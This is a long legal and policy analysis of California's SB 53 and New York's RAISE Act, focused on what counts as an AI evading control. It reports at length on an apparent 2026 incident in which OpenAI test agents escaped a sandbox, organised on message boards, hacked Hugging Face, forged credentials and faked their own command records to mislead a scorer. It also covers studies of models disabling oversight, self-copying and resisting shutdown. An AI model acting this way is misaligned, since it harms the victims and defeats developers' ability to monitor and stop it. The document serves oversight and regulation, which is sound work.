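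If someone steals a model's weights, the thief has taken them out of the developer's control, and the model itself has not evaded control. The model does evade control if it helps with the theft, for example by copying its own weights to an outside server, or if the thief later orders it to stop and it moves to another machine instead. Neither law refers to an *authorised* user, so the thief should count as a user. Otherwise, a stolen model that escaped from its thief could fall outside the prong even though nobody controlled it.

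A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer shut down other people's copies. Those copies have no developer control to evade, so their ordinary use doesn't satisfy the prong. But if a copy evades the control of the person running it, the developer can't step in. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore has to consider whether users could stop the model on their own.

*Resisting shutdown.* A model that hides a running copy of itself after a shutdown order has evaded control, but one that objects to the order and then stops has not. Some models may have good reason to keep running when a user tells them to stop, such as a safety system that the developer designed to survive an accidental shutdown. The last column has an exception for this situation.

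OpenAI's models left a test environment before the Hugging Face breach. When a company tests its own model, it is both developer and user, but an outside laboratory testing the model is a user. It also matters how the model got out. A model defeats a control if it exploits a flaw in the barrier to reach a forbidden network, but not if it opens a web page when nobody had blocked the internet or told it to stay offline.

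The best of the three interpretations is that evading either the developer or the user is enough, but following the developer's safety rules normally isn't evasion. Requiring the model to evade both would read "or" as "and". It would also exclude the hospital's agent for as long as the developer could theoretically intervene, even if nobody at the company knew about the problem.

### What the evasion prong adds

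The evasion prong often overlaps with the autonomous-conduct prong. A model that evades everyone's control is usually also acting without meaningful oversight, because oversight means little if the overseer can't stop the model. If the model then hacks into a power company, both prongs apply.

The evasion prong adds harm from conduct that would not be a listed crime or a cyberattack. A metals company has an agent trade copper with the company's money. The agent starts losing heavily, and the managers order it to stop. It has already moved its work to a server that they don't know about, and it continues to place genuine orders through the company's account until it has lost $1.3 billion. No one has been deceived into selling copper, and the agent has not taken anything for itself. Buying copper is perfectly legal. (The company could argue that the agent's access became unauthorised when the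 managers told it to stop, which might make the later trades a cyberattack, but the evasion prong makes that argument unnecessary.)

The evasion prong can also cover accidental harm. An agent that controls a dam's gates might miscalculate the water level and keep overriding the engineers who try to correct it. If the resulting flood kills 70 people, the deaths may not amount to murder or assault, particularly if the agent's data showed no danger. The prong would still apply because the agent defeated the engineers' attempts to control it.

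If a model made a single error with floodgates and engineers corrected it as soon as they saw it, the error would not satisfy the prong, even if the flood had already killed 70 people. An unreliable model can be extremely dangerous without evading anyone's control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats reliability failures separately from loss of control.

### The abilities behind evasion

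The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven kinds of ability relevant to loss of control, including deception, persuasion and an AI system's ability to make and maintain copies of itself. Four broad abilities matter most for this prong.

A model that can work unaided for a long time has more opportunity to get out of control and can continue to cause harm once it has. A model that can recognise tests might behave well only during them, which would make its developer's results misleading. Concealment can delay attempts to intervene. A model may also exceed its permissions by finding a password or using a tool that its instructions ruled out.

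None of these abilities is harmful in itself. A company may want an agent that works all weekend, and a model that can recognise a test may be good at understanding its situation. The abilities are more concerning when a model combines them and tends to use them against people's wishes. This tendency matters more here than under the weapons prong, where a user can supply the harmful aim.

The risk of evasion also depends on where the model is used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies three factors: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the model can access, and what it has permission to do. A developer can therefore reduce the risk without changing the model. For example, an agent with no access to outside servers can't easily move to one, however capable it is.

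### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The June 2025 report by Newsom's expert group found that evidence for "loss of control concerns" had grown, in a passage quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation. At the time, that evidence came mostly from experiments. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cited models that had disabled simulated oversight and made false statements about it afterwards. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied what it was told were its own weights to a new server.

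The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that models showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control in its narrow sense. Models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and they lost track of long tasks. The conclusion about long tasks is now out of date, because GPT-6 Astra typically worked for almost two days without human help in the UK institute's network tests.

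METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined the agents that developers use internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how the companies monitored them. METR assessed whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but could not make one highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

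This is unusually good evidence because it concerns real companies and their unreleased models. It is also directly relevant to the prong, since agents that run without their developer's knowledge have evaded the developer's control. But the companies took part voluntarily, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public learning of it. METR also acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

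Developers also publish their own assessments. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, the risk that its models act against people's intentions when much is at stake. In October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, although it made no redactions. Such a review can find weak arguments in a risk report, but it can't independently test the model.

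Several incidents in 2026 involved real computer systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by major developers' agents, including going against what users wanted, escaping from test environments and faking results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rates three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 on its loss-of-control scale. In each, a model crossed its intended boundaries and acted against real systems without specific authorisation.

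The 44 cases don't show how often agents behave this way, because nobody knows how many agents were running without trouble. The cases also vary widely in seriousness. An agent that breaks into another company is plainly harder to control than a careless employee, but one that fakes a result may not be.

### Whether the results come from contrived tests

Many of the experiments put models in situations that would rarely arise in normal use. Some models were told to achieve a goal at all costs, and some faced an emergency in which they could achieve their goal only by taking the harmful option. A sceptic could say that the models were following instructions or acting out a familiar story about a machine that resists being switched off.

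Uuk and colleagues provide the most careful support for this criticism. They graded 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 on whether each measured what it claimed to, how fully it did so, and whether its results would carry over to the real world. No study did well on the last criterion. Two studies found signs of self-preservation, but both relied on artificial crises, and role-play remained a possible explanation. In one of them, the worrying behaviour fell substantially when researchers removed explicit information about the threat to the model's values. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence on self-preservation and strategic deception as only "weakly plausible". The two studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results.

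They also rated situational awareness, which includes the ability to recognise tests, as "weakly implausible". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that leading models were starting to show it reliably. Part of the disagreement is about measurement, because a model might recognise a public test only from having seen the questions in training. Either way, the results are less useful to a developer if the model behaves differently in tests.

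Uuk and colleagues use "weakly plausible" to describe the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the risk, so they don't conclude that the risk is small. They also point out that researchers may never be able to responsibly run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities. Letting a model copy itself freely across the internet would be a very realistic experiment, but nobody should run it. If regulators dismissed every result from an artificial test, they might not have evidence they accepted until after a disaster.

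The incidents of 2026 weaken the criticism further. Nobody at the UK institute wanted agents to invent identities and approach real people, and the owners of the German-language wiki were not taking part in an experiment. The incidents show that such behaviour can occur without a researcher designing a situation to provoke it. The models were still performing unusual tasks, some in security tests, so an ordinary customer's agent might behave differently.

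The role-play explanation also matters less legally than scientifically. If a model copies itself to an outside server because it is imitating a character from a novel, the copy still exists and may be just as hard to shut down. Role-play would be a good answer if the prong required an intention to escape, but on the better reading the test is whether the model's behaviour defeated the control.

A developer could argue more strongly that the risk is not material. In March 2026, METR found that rogue deployments were not highly robust. This supported the view that evasion was foreseeable but unlikely to lead to a disaster, since agents that staff can quickly find and stop have little time to cause $1 billion in damage. But METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and by December GPT-6.2 Astra could take control of a hardened test network by itself.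 A developer that now calls the risk immaterial needs newer evidence than METR's March assessment.

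## The 2026 Hugging Face breach as a test of the definition

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to do this. California's officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack to the state, but lawyers who have studied the law's wording are less sure.

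### How the agents came to attack another company

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. Some tasks turned out to be impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran the test with reduced safeguards, because it wanted to measure how well the models could hack. It kept the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without direct internet access. They could reach one shared internal service to install software, and they got out through that service. OpenAI gives these dates:

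- **12 May:** During a training run, an agent leaves a note in the shared service asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent uses the service to reach the internet.
- **4–5 July:** Heavy agent activity crashes the service. OpenAI's security team opens an incident and later rebuilds the service, which happens to wipe the agents' messages. An internal team had noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people leading the response don't know that the agents have a message board.
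- **8 July:** Agents in the hacking test set up a new message board and get back onto the internet.
- **10–12 July:** Agents find 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials, exploit previously unknown flaws to run commands on the company's servers, and gain administrator-level control of several server clusters.
- **13–19 July:** Agents turn back to OpenAI's own network and gain administrator access to a research cluster.
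- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it. It doesn't know whose.
- **19–21 July:** An alert leads OpenAI to the activity. It makes the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July and discloses its role the next day.

Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

Staff from METR and from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

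The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to generate the hidden data without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The known damage was modest, and nobody has reported an injury. The agents obtained some private data and many internal credentials, and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI (2026) also found that the models used four accounts on four other services during the attack.

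Outsiders have checked only part of this account. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could examine only events between 26 June and 13 July. Their review did not cover the company's response, so OpenAI is the only source for what its staff knew in May and early July.

### Similar incidents at other companies

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days. Mission Local reports that their models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' working systems. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the May takeover of the German wiki that the agents used as a message board.

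KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a rather different case from April, when a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's model Mythos to escape from an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then found a way to reach the wider internet. The researcher had asked for the breakout, which matters for how the law treats evaluations.

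### The conduct fits two prongs, but the harm is too small

The attack on Hugging Face fits the autonomous-conduct prong closely. Breaking into a company's servers and taking its data is a cyberattack. The agents had permission to attack the test's target software, but not Hugging Face. One of them called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning.

No human at OpenAI was meaningfully overseeing the attack. Staff had started the test, but they learned about the break-in a week after it happened. Hugging Face's security team detected the agents and stopped them, which should not count as "human intervention", though a company could argue that it does. If a victim's resistance counted, the prong would exclude any attack that somebody noticed and fought.

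The evasion prong fits too, because the models defeated a barrier that OpenAI had built to keep them off the internet.

But the breach was not a catastrophe in the statutory sense, because both prongs also require the scale condition, and the breach fell far short of it. Nobody died or was hurt, and nobody has published an estimate of the cost. If Hugging Face had spent $20 million on investigation and repairs, that would be 2% of the $1 billion threshold.

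### Three kinds of incident that require injury or disaster

OpenAI had to file a report only if the breach was a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026) go through the four kinds of critical safety incident in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The four kinds are the same in the California and New York laws and in a newer Illinois law, SB 315. Only California's law was in force at the time.

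Three of the four categories are easy to rule out. Harm from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk requires a disaster on the scale set by the definition. Loss of control describes what happened well, but it counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to tampering with or stealing a model's weights. OpenAI has not reported that the agents copied any weights, but under this rule even copying an entire unreleased model to a server abroad would not have required a report without a death or injury.

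That leaves deception, which can count even if nobody is harmed. Arnold and Llerena found each of its conditions uncertain: whether the agents deceived OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring, whether the exception for evaluations applied, and whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

In July, when the public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide anything, Arnold and Llerena pointed out that the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task.

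The August investigation filled much of that gap. METR found that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete the records of their own work. They developed a technique that made a record show one command when the agent had run another. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained faked entries, although all the faking they saw was small in scale.

OpenAI could fairly argue that the agents meant to cheat on a test, not to subvert the company's controls, but a check for cheating is a kind of control. The agents believed that the scorer would read their records to catch cheating, and security staff also rely on these records to find out what an agent did. It shouldn't matter that the scorer never read them, because the law requires only that a model "uses" deceptive techniques, whether or not they work.

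A simpler example of deception occurred on 13 July, when the agents forged administrator credentials for OpenAI's shared service, according to the company's timeline. Using a false identity to get past an access control is deceptive in the ordinary sense. Hackers use false credentials so often that this reading could make nearly every intrusion into a developer's own network count as deception, but the remaining conditions would still exclude most intrusions, so the state would not receive an excessive number of reports.

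### The exception for evaluations

KQED reported that California's law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local similarly describes reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation.

Both summaries make the exception broader than it is. The law excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. ExploitGym measures whether a model can exploit a particular piece of software. Arnold and Llerena observe that nothing suggests anyone designed it to test whether agents would attack a real company. It also didn't test whether agents would falsify records.

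Anthropic's test in April is closer to what the exception is for. If a researcher challenges a model to get out of a sandbox and the model tricks the sandbox's monitor to do so, the company has learned what it set out to learn, and a report to the state would add little. But the exception might not cover what the model did after it got out.

OpenAI's best argument is that a hacking test with the safeguards off invites a model to attack any obstacle, including the sandbox. If courts accepted this, a developer could avoid reports by describing its tests broadly, because a test of "cyber capabilities" would excuse almost anything a model did on a computer. The exception also can't apply to the events of May and June, because the agents were in training then, not in an evaluation.

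### Whether the deception demonstrated a greater risk

Arnold and Llerena think the hardest condition to meet is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk." They note that better hacking skills make a model more dangerous, but that most other improvements in AI do too. Because the breach caused little financial harm and no injuries, they consider it too remote from a future disaster to satisfy the condition easily.

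The low harm is not by itself a strong reason to exclude the breach. The condition concerns risk, and an incident can reveal a risk without hurting anyone, as a near miss between two airliners can reveal a problem with air traffic control. If the condition required serious harm, the rule on deception would add almost nothing to the other three.

There is good evidence that the breach revealed a greater risk. OpenAI wrote in July that it showed "theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings", and in August it called the breach a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, used the same phrase in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Hundreds of agents that OpenAI had tried to keep apart organised themselves, found previously unknown flaws in two companies' systems and kept going for days before OpenAI noticed.

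However, the wording leaves room for a narrower defence, because the *deception* itself has to occur in a manner that demonstrates the increased risk. One could accept that the attack was alarming and still regard the faked records as a minor part of it, since they were few and aimed at getting a better score. The forged credentials are harder to dismiss this way because they helped the agents take over part of OpenAI's infrastructure.

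The law also doesn't specify the baseline for an increase in risk. If the baseline is the developer's last assessment, a company that had already predicted such behaviour could say that it learned nothing new from the breach, while a more complacent company would have to report the same event.

Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", before the investigators had published their findings on faked records. Mission Local reports his conclusion but no reasoning on the separate conditions. The evidence available since 26 August makes a stronger case for a mandatory report than his testimony suggests, though that case isn't certain to succeed. His conclusion is best defended by disputing the link between the deception and the increased risk, while the exception for evaluations gives it little support.

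Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's new AI safety bill, still says the question is unclear. California Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack.

### What OpenAI's framework had to address anyway

A developer has to judge catastrophic risk by what its models could do, and a harmless-looking incident can be strong evidence of what they could do. The dispute over reporting therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI's models posed a catastrophic risk.

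The agents in this case were looking for information about a test. Hugging Face distributes models and datasets to many other companies, and the credentials the agents found let them change files as well as read them. Agents with the same skills but a more destructive goal could try to hide malicious code in a popular download, which might spread to thousands of users before anyone noticed. Such an attack could cause more than $1 billion in damage, and a court might well treat it as a single incident.

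After July 2026, OpenAI could hardly call an unsupervised cyberattack or an escape from a sandbox unforeseeable. Whether the risk remained material depended on what the company did next. It quarantined the research model, delayed some of its training runs, and began to build more isolated sandboxes and to monitor its agents' reasoning more closely. (Whether the models crossed one of the company's own capability thresholds is a separate question.)

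OpenAI had to cover this kind of behaviour in its framework. It also had to include any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use in its regular summaries to the state, even if no incident report was due.

But a quarterly summary is a poor substitute for an incident report. It can arrive three months later. It also describes the developer's assessment of the risk, which may leave out how the agents escaped or how long the company took to notice.

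### Arguments for and against a high bar

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the state did not mean the law to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". This is somewhat reasonable, because large companies deal with intrusions constantly, and a small state office that received thousands of routine reports could easily miss an important one. Newsom's office added that SB 53 "was designed to be updated" as threats change.

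Mandatory reports could also discourage companies from looking for problems. METR's report acknowledges a similar concern. AI developers might stop inviting outsiders to examine serious incidents if the investigators were too harsh. This worry affected some of the investigators' editing and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

Yet an attack by a company's own models on another business is not a routine cybersecurity incident, so a law could cover it without covering every phishing email. Arnold and Llerena's more basic objection to the present rules is that a developer often can't tell whether a model was being deceptive, or whether an event shows an increased risk, until somebody has investigated. The law makes reporting depend on the answers, when reports should help the government find them.

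They would require reports of events that are unexpected, that show advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. The breach would meet all three criteria. To limit the burden on companies, they suggest longer deadlines for less urgent events and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. They also want the state to be able to ask follow-up questions, because existing laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. Even if OpenAI had been obliged to report the breach, its report might have contained less information than its blog.

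Voluntary disclosure worked fairly well here, but partly by luck. Hugging Face had already announced the attack when OpenAI found out that its own models were responsible. A break-in that the victim never noticed would have been much easier to keep quiet.

The reporting rules in SB 1047 and in New York's June 2025 text would have fit the breach better, because some of their categories required neither injury nor deception. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. OpenAI could still have disputed that the breach increased risk under either text.

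### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, a law it did not support until after Newsom signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potentially serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

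This definition has no minimum level of harm and doesn't depend on deception, so it would cover the attack on Hugging Face. But it seems to leave out the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster, because no third party was involved. It would probably also leave out a model that copied itself to a rented server without stealing anything, although that could be far more dangerous.

Darren Kimura, the head of an AI software company, said that expensive monitoring under the proposal could create a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the safeguards might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had itself warned Newsom a year earlier that young companies often can't absorb the costs of regulation. The worry about competitors is weaker if the new duties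 apply only to the few companies that can afford to train frontier models.

### The state's November recommendations

OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting report came out on 18 November.

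The Governor of California's summary of the report recommends wider incident reporting and independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. Companies would need a verified plan for shutting down their models. The state would gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

These recommendations did not change anyone's legal duties. Newsom leaves office in January, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

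### AB 1, the ASSURE Act

On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act*, a bill to rewrite SB 53. The table compares the bill with SB 53, based on the Act (2026) and Mowshowitz's reading of it in *RTFB* (2026).

| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold for a frontier model | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
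| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million a year | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline when lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | One hour |
| Outside oversight | The developer describes its own use of outside assessors | The state assigns evaluators to work inside large developers |
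| Emergency powers | None | The Office of Emergency Services can issue orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it |
| Recursive self-improvement | Counts only if it could lead to a disaster through one of the prongs | Treated as a catastrophic risk |

According to its summary, the bill would extend incident reporting to the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026. It would also require developers to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, whereas SB 53 lets them decide when to do so. That requirement would matter for systems like the research model in the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI never planned to release. The spending test would cover a well-funded start-up that has no revenue yet.

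A faster deadline alone would have made little difference in July. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July and told the public on 21 July, which is about as fast as AB 1 would require. Requiring a report of the 5 July security incident within 24 hours could have helped much more, because the state would have known about it several days before the agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's servers. But the staff handling that incident did not yet understand what the agents were doing, so their report might have described little more than a crashed service and some stolen access rights.

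State-assigned evaluators would address that problem more directly. They wouldn't need the developer's invitation, and a developer would find it harder to exclude its own incident response from their review, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood Research.

Adding recursive self-improvement would be the biggest change to the definition of catastrophic risk. The three prongs all describe something a model does that contributes to a disaster. Suppose a model designs a more capable successor without human input, and the successor behaves well. Under SB 53, this would count as a catastrophic risk only if it could lead to a disaster through one of the prongs. Under AB 1, as Mowshowitz describes it, the self-improvement would itself be a catastrophic risk.

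The case for treating self-improvement this way is that people could lose track of what they are building before any of the prongs clearly applies. By the time one does, it may be too late for a risk assessment to help. But it is hard to decide where self-improvement begins. AI models already write much of the code at leading AI companies, and an engineer who approves a plan in the morning and reads the results a week later is still providing some human input. The wording will need to deal with this problem, as "meaningful human oversight" does now.

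Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill but expects legislators to fix some technical faults, so its details may well change. A companion bill, SB 27, would go further by limiting how much computing power companies can use for AI research and development. White writes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that California's legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. The RAISE Act, which uses the definition that AB 1 would replace in California, will have taken effect three days earlier.

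## The capability thresholds developers set for each prong

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define catastrophic risk in terms of a disaster, but a developer has to judge its model before one happens, using capability thresholds that it writes itself. The only detail about their form in AGORA's copy of SB 53 is that they "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", and the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act has the same wording.

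### From a statutory harm to a threshold

To turn the harm in the statute into a working threshold, a developer has to choose the capability that could cause the harm, a test for that capability, the result that triggers action, and the safeguard that follows. The cyberattack part of the autonomous-conduct prong is a good example.

The statute defines the harm as a single incident in which a model carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and causes more than $1 billion in damage. The developer first needs a plausible scenario for how this could happen, such as a model breaking into a small software company and hiding destructive code in an update for thousands of customers.

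The model would have to be able to get into the company's network, take over the system that builds the software, alter the product unnoticed and write code that spreads. The developer might conclude that models already write good enough code, and that the main obstacle is finding unknown flaws in well-defended systems. It would then base its threshold on the ability to find those flaws.

The developer could test the model by giving it real programs and counting the flaws it finds, or by letting it attack a simulated network. The choice matters because an attack fails if any stage fails. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) therefore multiplies together the chances of success at each stage. A model that gets through each of five stages 80% of the time completes the whole attack about 33% of the time. At 95% per stage, it succeeds about 77% of the time.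 A test of one stage would show only a modest improvement, even though the chance of a complete attack had more than doubled.

Anterola and colleagues would set the level of a threshold by the expected harm that AI adds. They calculate this as the number of attempts a year, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from each success, minus the harm that would have happened without AI. Suppose that attackers without AI make ten attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, and that each success causes $2 billion in damage. The expected damage is $200 million a year. If a model raised the number of attempts to 30 and the chance of success to 2%, the expected damage would be $1.2 billion a year, so the model would add $1 billion a year.

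The developer then has to decide how much added harm is too much and which test score corresponds to that amount. This is the hardest step, because a test on a simulated network can't show how many criminals would attempt a real attack.

Limiting the model to vetted users is a safeguard that might cut the added harm by 90%, to $100 million a year. But it would not stop a model from attacking someone during internal testing, so the developer also needs isolated test environments and a way to detect and stop an attack.

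Two companies can make these choices quite differently under the same sentence of the statute. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold describes the result, "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

### Compliance frameworks and voluntary policies

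OpenAI and Anthropic each set thresholds in two documents. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, as its frontier AI framework under SB 53. The document also summarises OpenAI's compliance with the EU's code of practice. The older Preparedness Framework remains the company's own policy and goes beyond the law in places. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary safety policy".

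SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its frontier AI framework, so a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy is harder to enforce. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk applies to every document, so a company could not safely promise a pause that it never intended to make. But the ban would probably not help if the company made the promise sincerely and dropped it later.

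Anthropic's summary of its compliance framework lists tiers for cyber offence, CBRN threats, and AI sabotage and loss of control, which correspond at least roughly to the three prongs. The more detailed thresholds in the table come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). That policy separates the company's own plans, which don't depend on what competitors do, from recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

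METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the policies of twelve developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The table's entries for Google DeepMind and xAI date from late 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The xAI entries come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

| Prong | Developer | Capability and threshold wording | How firm it is |
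|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | OpenAI, Tier 2 | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats | In the SB 53 framework, but a "holistic judgment" decides whether a model has reached it |
| Weapons | OpenAI, Tier 3 | Enabling an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or making a biological threat without human intervention | Same as Tier 2 |
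| Weapons | Anthropic, known weapons | Ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons | Firm plan to keep current protections or better, in a voluntary policy |
| Weapons | Anthropic, new weapons | Ability to "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts | Firm plan to extend those protections to more uses; stronger ones are only a recommendation to the industry |
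| Weapons | xAI | Answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries | A number |
| Autonomous conduct: cyberattacks | OpenAI, Tier 2 | Automating complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | In the SB 53 framework, by holistic judgment |
| Autonomous conduct: cyberattacks | OpenAI, Tier 3 | Exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems "without human intervention", or carrying out new attack strategies from a high-level goal | Same as Tier 2 |
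| Autonomous conduct: cyberattacks | Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Loose, because "severe" has no number |
| Autonomous conduct: the four crimes | OpenAI | Named under loss of control, but no tier describes them | No specific threshold |
| Evasion | OpenAI, Tier 2 | Expert-level work on long tasks, and the ability to "reliably evade detection" | "Exploratory" |
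| Evasion | OpenAI, Tier 3 | Enough stealth that monitoring can't reliably rule out "evasion of human control" | "Exploratory" |
| Evasion | Anthropic | Plausible ability to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely | Firm plan to report on the risk; the standard of safety is a recommendation to the industry |
| Evasion | xAI | Lying less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty | A number |

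xAI's thresholds are the easiest to check, but the first one doesn't measure a capability. A model that answers 1 in 25 restricted questions meets it, although the model may know the answers to all 25. The limit is a test of the model's refusals, while SB 53 asks whether a model "has capabilities" that could pose a catastrophic risk. The honesty test is closer to the evasion prong, since a model that lies is harder to control, but a model could be perfectly honest about refusing to shut down.

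Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes in two areas, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and has no category for loss of control. Its strictest response is to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the scenarios leading to such an outcome. The word "uniquely" could weaken this threshold considerably, because Meta might conclude that its model enabled nothing unique if a competitor's model already made the same attack possible. SB 53's exclusion for public information doesn't allow that argument, because it doesn't count another foundation model as a public source.

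OpenAI's framework also has less detail than its tiers suggest. OpenAI measures models against performance levels set in advance, but the framework doesn't give those levels or name the tests. OpenAI describes its cyber tiers as "measurable thresholds", but none of them contains a number. This may satisfy California's requirement to describe OpenAI's "approach", but it is harder to defend under New York's requirement of a description "in detail". A company may redact performance levels to protect public safety or trade secrets, but it must explain the redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years.

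### Whether a framework needs a threshold for every prong

Both laws require a developer's framework to cover the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". Neither law mentions the individual prongs in this requirement, so it isn't clear whether a developer can leave one out.

A company that wanted to omit a threshold could rely on the phrase "thresholds used by the large frontier developer". On this reading, a framework only has to describe the thresholds the company has, so a company with none for extortion has nothing to describe. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* similarly concludes that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions". This goes too far, because the developer must also carry out what it discloses. A company could also have a good reason to omit a threshold.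 For example, a nuclear threshold would be a formality if the company has honestly concluded that its model poses no foreseeable and material risk of a nuclear disaster.

The opposite reading relies on the definition of catastrophic risk, which includes all three prongs. Thresholds that measure only biology and hacking can't identify a model that is good at evading control. Another of the framework's ten required subjects is the risk from internal use, including from a model that circumvents oversight, so the framework must already address something close to evasion. California's instruction to interpret SB 53 liberally also supports this reading.

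The second reading is better, though it doesn't require exactly three thresholds. A single threshold for long unsupervised work might serve both the autonomous-conduct and evasion prongs, while the weapons prong may need one threshold for novices and another for experts. A developer should also be able to omit a prong if it explains why its models pose no foreseeable and material risk of that kind. Since July 2026, a developer would find this hard to explain for the evasion prong.

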